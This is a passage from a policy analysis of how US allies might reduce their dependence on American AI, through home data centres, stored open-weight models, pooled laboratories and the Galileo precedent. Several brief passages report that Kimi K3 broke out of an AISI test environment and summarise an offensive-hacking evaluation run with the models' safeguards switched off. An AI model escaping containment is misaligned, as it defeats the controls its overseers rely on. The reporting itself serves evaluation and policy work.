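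Allies still made different choices about Huawei. Australia had excluded the company in August 2018, largely on its own security advice. Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G network. Germany imposed no ban, and only in 2024 agreed with its phone companies to remove Huawei from the core of their networks by the end of 2026. Hungary kept working with the company. There is no public evidence that the United States carried out its threat against Germany, which would also have deprived American agencies of German intelligence.

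The foreign direct product rule had more effect than the threat, at least in Britain. In May 2020 the United States used the rule to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment built with substitutes, and in July the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Political pressure from Washington and from the government's own MPs also mattered, but the rule changed the technical advice behind the January decision.

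Washington could tolerate these differences because one country's choice of network equipment does not undo another's. Australia's network is no less secure if Germany keeps Huawei antennas, although messages between the two countries may pass through equipment in Germany. But if a Dutch company sells China an immersion lithography machine, China gets what Japan has refused to supply. An ally that departs from Washington's policy should therefore expect Washington to be more patient about what it buys from China than about what it sells there.

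## What allies can do to depend less

An ally that doubts that American policy will last can spend money to depend less on the United States. Governments usually call this goal "sovereign AI", a phrase that can mean anything from keeping hospital records in the country to manufacturing chips. The table lists five things a state might control, from cheapest to most expensive. The costs in the first four rows are rough estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski.

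| What the state controls | What it needs | Rough cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its data | Laws on who may use the data, and the power to audit AI systems | Mostly legal and administrative | The EU's data protection rules |
| Where models run | Data centres at home for ministries and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer |
| Weights | Stored copies, adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per adapted model | India's Sarvam models |
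| Frontier training | A very large data centre and a team that knows how to use it | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model in 2026, perhaps $1–3 billion by late 2027 | Only the United States and China |
| Chips | Factories, lithography machines and memory | Tens of billions of dollars for one advanced factory | No country controls every step |

A middle-sized state can afford to control its data, its machines and its copies of model weights, but even rich governments would struggle to train frontier models independently. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would hold fewer chips than Colossus 2, an American site with some 550,000. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put $148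 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and publishes its own Falcon models, but it still runs them on American chips under American conditions.

In CNAS's index of national AI projects, about 70% had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. CNAS concludes that national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. That is true, but the layers differ in how quickly a country can lose the use of them. A country that replaces an American hosted service, which can stop in an afternoon, with American chips on its own soil gets hardware that keeps working for years.

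Woodward and Rogoyski advise most states not to try to compete at the frontier of AI. They recommend combining US guarantees, domestic computing power, stored copies of open-weight models and joint projects, while training specialists and fixing basic security. The next table compares the main options, along with the one they reject. Its entries for delay and effect on trust are rough judgements.

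| Option | Protects against | Cost | Delay | Effect on American trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Sudden cut-offs, if Washington keeps its word | Concessions rather than money | Months to years | Good |
| Running models at home | Loss of a hosted service or a cable | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | About a year | Small, since the chips are American |
| Open-weight models kept ready | Withdrawal by any supplier | Little beyond the machines to run them | Days, once the machines exist | Strained if the models are Chinese |
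| Pooling with other allies | Dependence that no member could end alone | Billions, shared | Many years | Good if the United States leads, otherwise uncertain |
| Frontier models at home | Most cut-offs, except of chips | Billions, rising every year | Years | Uncertain |

### A promise of continued supply

Governments already give each other assurances about energy and defence supplies. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to seek the same for AI: published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the supply stops. Washington would ask for something in return, as it did when it got the Emirates to limit their cooperation with China.

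Such a promise is hardest to keep in an emergency. If somebody finds a way past a model's safeguards, no American official will wait out a 90-day notice period. Woodward and Rogoyski more practically propose keeping the model open to allied cyber agencies, power companies and incident responders while closing it to the general public. This is a much smaller commitment for the United States, because a few hundred vetted users add little risk. But the developer has to know beforehand who they are. In June 2026 Anthropic shut out everyone because it couldn't tell its users apart in time. An ally should therefore register its essential users before an emergency.

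Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries. But they say only the United States and China produce frontier models, so following this advice literally would lead a Polish ministry to a Chinese hosted service, which it would have good reason to refuse. A second American supplier would give little protection against an export order. For most allied governments, the useful part of the advice is the third supplier listed, an open-weight model run on the government's own machines.

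### Machines at home

Their estimate of those machines' cost is sound. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per installed chip, so the smallest recommended set-up would cost about $2–3 million. A government with $100 million could buy 30 to 50 of them. That might cover its most sensitive work, but not the needs of every bank and factory in the country.

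A government can also add computing capacity quickly. Britain's public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second) within a year of the government's January 2025 plan. Larger new machines take longer, and the £750 million national supercomputer is not due until 2030. Owning chips protects a government only as long as the chips last. A ministry can keep using them after a quarrel with Washington, but it can't replace them without American permission.

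Woodward and Rogoyski want organisations to practise switching from the hosted model to one on their own machines, which would show them what stops working. Staff also have to contain the model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, Britain's AI testing institute. The model's developer warns that it may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. A hospital that runs such a model needs to limit which systems it can reach.

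The United States can hardly treat allies' efforts to depend less on it as disloyal. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed its own national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend the same to allies. A cheap fallback is also easier to justify. In the earlier worked example, halving the cost of hedging lowered the risk at which hedging becomes worthwhile from 9.8% to 3.8%.

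### How far behind the open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting how many months earlier a closed model first reached the same score. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for 2025. Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Epoch AI also tracks general ability, as does Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026).

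| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the gap on cyber tasks as real but narrowing, and AISI's figures support this up to the summer. Barry's later figure doesn't show further narrowing, but because he used different tests, it doesn't establish that the gap widened either.

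Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips and American laboratories have got better at blocking distillation. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one general index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. A gap this large is compatible with Raschka's 93 days. If a closed laboratory releases a much better model just after an open-weight model has matched the previous best, the open-weight model is still only a few months behind but may be able to do far less. An ally should therefore ask both how old its fallback is and which tasks it can do.

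The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) answers that question for hacking, using two kinds of task. In ExploitBench, the model is given 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and has to turn each into a working attack. In "The Last Ones", it has to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

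| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | Not stated here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not stated here | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 |

The single complete attack is weak evidence, because one success in ten tries is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders, setting off alarms had no consequences for the attacker, and the testers gave the model its first foothold. Kimi K3 can probably break into a small, badly protected company, but the assessment is little evidence of how it would fare against a bank.

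For an allied defender, the practical gap may be smaller than these scores suggest. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. That makes Kimi K3 useful to a security team, but also dangerous if attackers use it. When Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, suffered a cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the request. It used a Chinese GLM model instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on work by the research firm RedMonk.

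### Most of the best ones are Chinese

RedMonk found that, with a few exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron, the largest and strongest open-weight models come from China. An ally that keeps the Chinese models as a backup in case the United States restricts access to its own therefore depends on China for newer versions.

Beijing has been considering limits on overseas access to Chinese AI models since at least July 2026, when officials discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the Chinese commerce and science ministries published draft rules. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of performance or use,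 according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). No released Chinese model was thought to meet the training threshold, but four met the size threshold, including Kimi K3. Alibaba's planned models would also meet it, with 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

The draft would leave much unrestricted. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and use of a model over a network, though installing a restricted model on foreign machines would count as an export. For new open-source releases, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences once the company has registered the export, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to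 ensure safety*. Registration has been compulsory since 16 October, but the licence requirement was still a proposal when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared on 3 December.

Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is leaving the outflow open while making clear that it can close it. The text of the draft fits this reading, since an automatic licence is easy to turn into an ordinary one. Companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of theirs. Moonshot did this to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model with the shortest general lag, so that model may be a poorer guide than its predecessor to what attackers can do.

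Washington could weaken this hedge too. In late July the White House hinted at barring American companies from using Chinese models, and by the end of that week 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. Storing the weights costs very little and protects against restrictions by either Washington or Beijing, since neither can recall a file on a disk in Warsaw. A lawyer should still read the licence. TechInformed notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own terms, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest open model, which could matter to a private power company.

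Allies could also keep an American open-weight model. By Raschka's count, choosing Amazon Ergo over Kimi K3.1 Pro adds 84 days of lag, which many defence ministries would accept to avoid a Chinese supplier. Planning is difficult, however, because American laboratories release such models when it suits them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving laboratories antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable weights on a fixed schedule after independent risk checks. Regular releases would help allies more than most diplomatic assurances, because Washington can't take back weights once they are published. Criminals would get the same weights, so the risk checks would have to be strict.

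### Sharing a laboratory

Allies that can't afford frontier training alone could do it together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would train frontier models at a few heavily guarded sites. It would start with a pilot project, raise investment as the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and then make agreements with adversaries. Members would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

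His argument about cost is strong. He calculates that if the growth in training continues, a frontier model in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. But sharing the cost does not by itself reduce dependence. If the laboratory is in Virginia, American law applies to the weights regardless of the founding agreement, and Japan's vote is worth little in a dispute with Washington. Giving every member a copy of the weights would solve that problem but create more targets for thieves. Absorbing the other projects would deepen the dependence, because an ally in a dispute with the partnership would have no other American laboratory to turn to.

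The voting rules matter as much as the location. If any member can veto any use, a single government can stop the rest from using the model in a crisis. Such a dispute can last years. Germany, which builds the Eurofighter jet with Britain, Italy and Spain, held up a British-led sale to Saudi Arabia for about five years, until January 2024. A sensible agreement would let each member use the model for its own defence without asking anyone, and require wide consent only for passing it to outsiders. The United States would find it hard to accept unrestricted defensive use, since an ally could then use the model in a conflict that Washington opposed.

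A European laboratory would remove the American vote from the agreement. It could train models in the planned gigafactories and keep copies in several member countries. The main attraction is that no single foreign order could stop a model already running in those countries. But the laboratory would still need American chips, and European industry pays roughly double the American price for electricity. Germany and France might also disagree with Poland about which uses deserve protection, as they have about much else in defence.

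### What Galileo cost

Europe has built its own alternative to an ally's technology before. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of losing the American GPS signal in a crisis was enough to make Europe build the Galileo satellite navigation system, despite decades of alliance. European governments also wanted the industrial benefits. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, at an estimated cost of a little over €3 billion. By the time the system began offering services in December 2016, it had cost about €10 billion.

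The United States at first objected to Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers that Galileo's planned signal would interfere with a new American military signal. The dispute was settled in 2004, when the Europeans agreed to change Galileo's signal so that American forces could jam it in a war without jamming their own. The alliance survived, largely because Europe addressed the specific American security concern while keeping the project.

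Pooling worked less well for Britain, because it replaced one dependence with another. Britain helped to pay for Galileo but lost access to its encrypted service for governments after voting to leave the EU. It considered building its own satellites, at an estimated cost of £3–5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020. An AI partnership would therefore need rules for members that leave.

Woodward and Rogoyski call the parallel between Galileo and frontier AI close. The motives are similar, but Galileo is a poor guide to what a European AI model would achieve. Ships can still navigate by a signal that was accurate in 2016, so Galileo could arrive late and still be useful. Delay would matter more for AI, and a European laboratory that started in 2026 and took 17 years would not deliver its model until 2043. Receivers can also combine GPS and Galileo to fix a position more accurately, so Europeans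 benefit from Galileo every day even while GPS is available, whereas a weaker second model would mostly be kept as a backup. And a satellite can serve another million users at no extra cost, while a model needs computing power for every answer.

### Training at the frontier alone

The rising cost of frontier training also explains why a single national effort falls behind. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, while better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability about every eight months. Suppose a state matches the frontier today and then spends the same amount every year. After T years, its budget buys the ability that the frontier had at time t, where

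3.5^t = 2^(1.5(T − t)).

The left side is how much more the leaders were spending at time t, and the right side is how much cheaper the same model has become since. The solution is t = 0.45T, so the state falls about six and a half months further behind every year. The calculation leaves out cheaper hardware, which would slow the decline, and the leaders' accumulated know-how, which would speed it up. If spending at the frontier grows more slowly, as Woodward and Rogoyski think it may, the state also falls behind more slowly.

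By the end of the first year, this state would be roughly as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight models, which it could have downloaded for free. That is a strong argument against a national frontier programme as long as somebody keeps publishing good weights. If China stopped publishing them and American companies did not release comparable models, a home-built model two years behind the frontier could be the best an ally had.

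A smaller training programme is easier to justify, because it maintains a domestic team that can adapt other people's models and check them for hidden flaws. A group of British firms is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, due in late 2026, for a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model. Hiring may also have become easier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Most of those who no longer move there are presumably working elsewhere.
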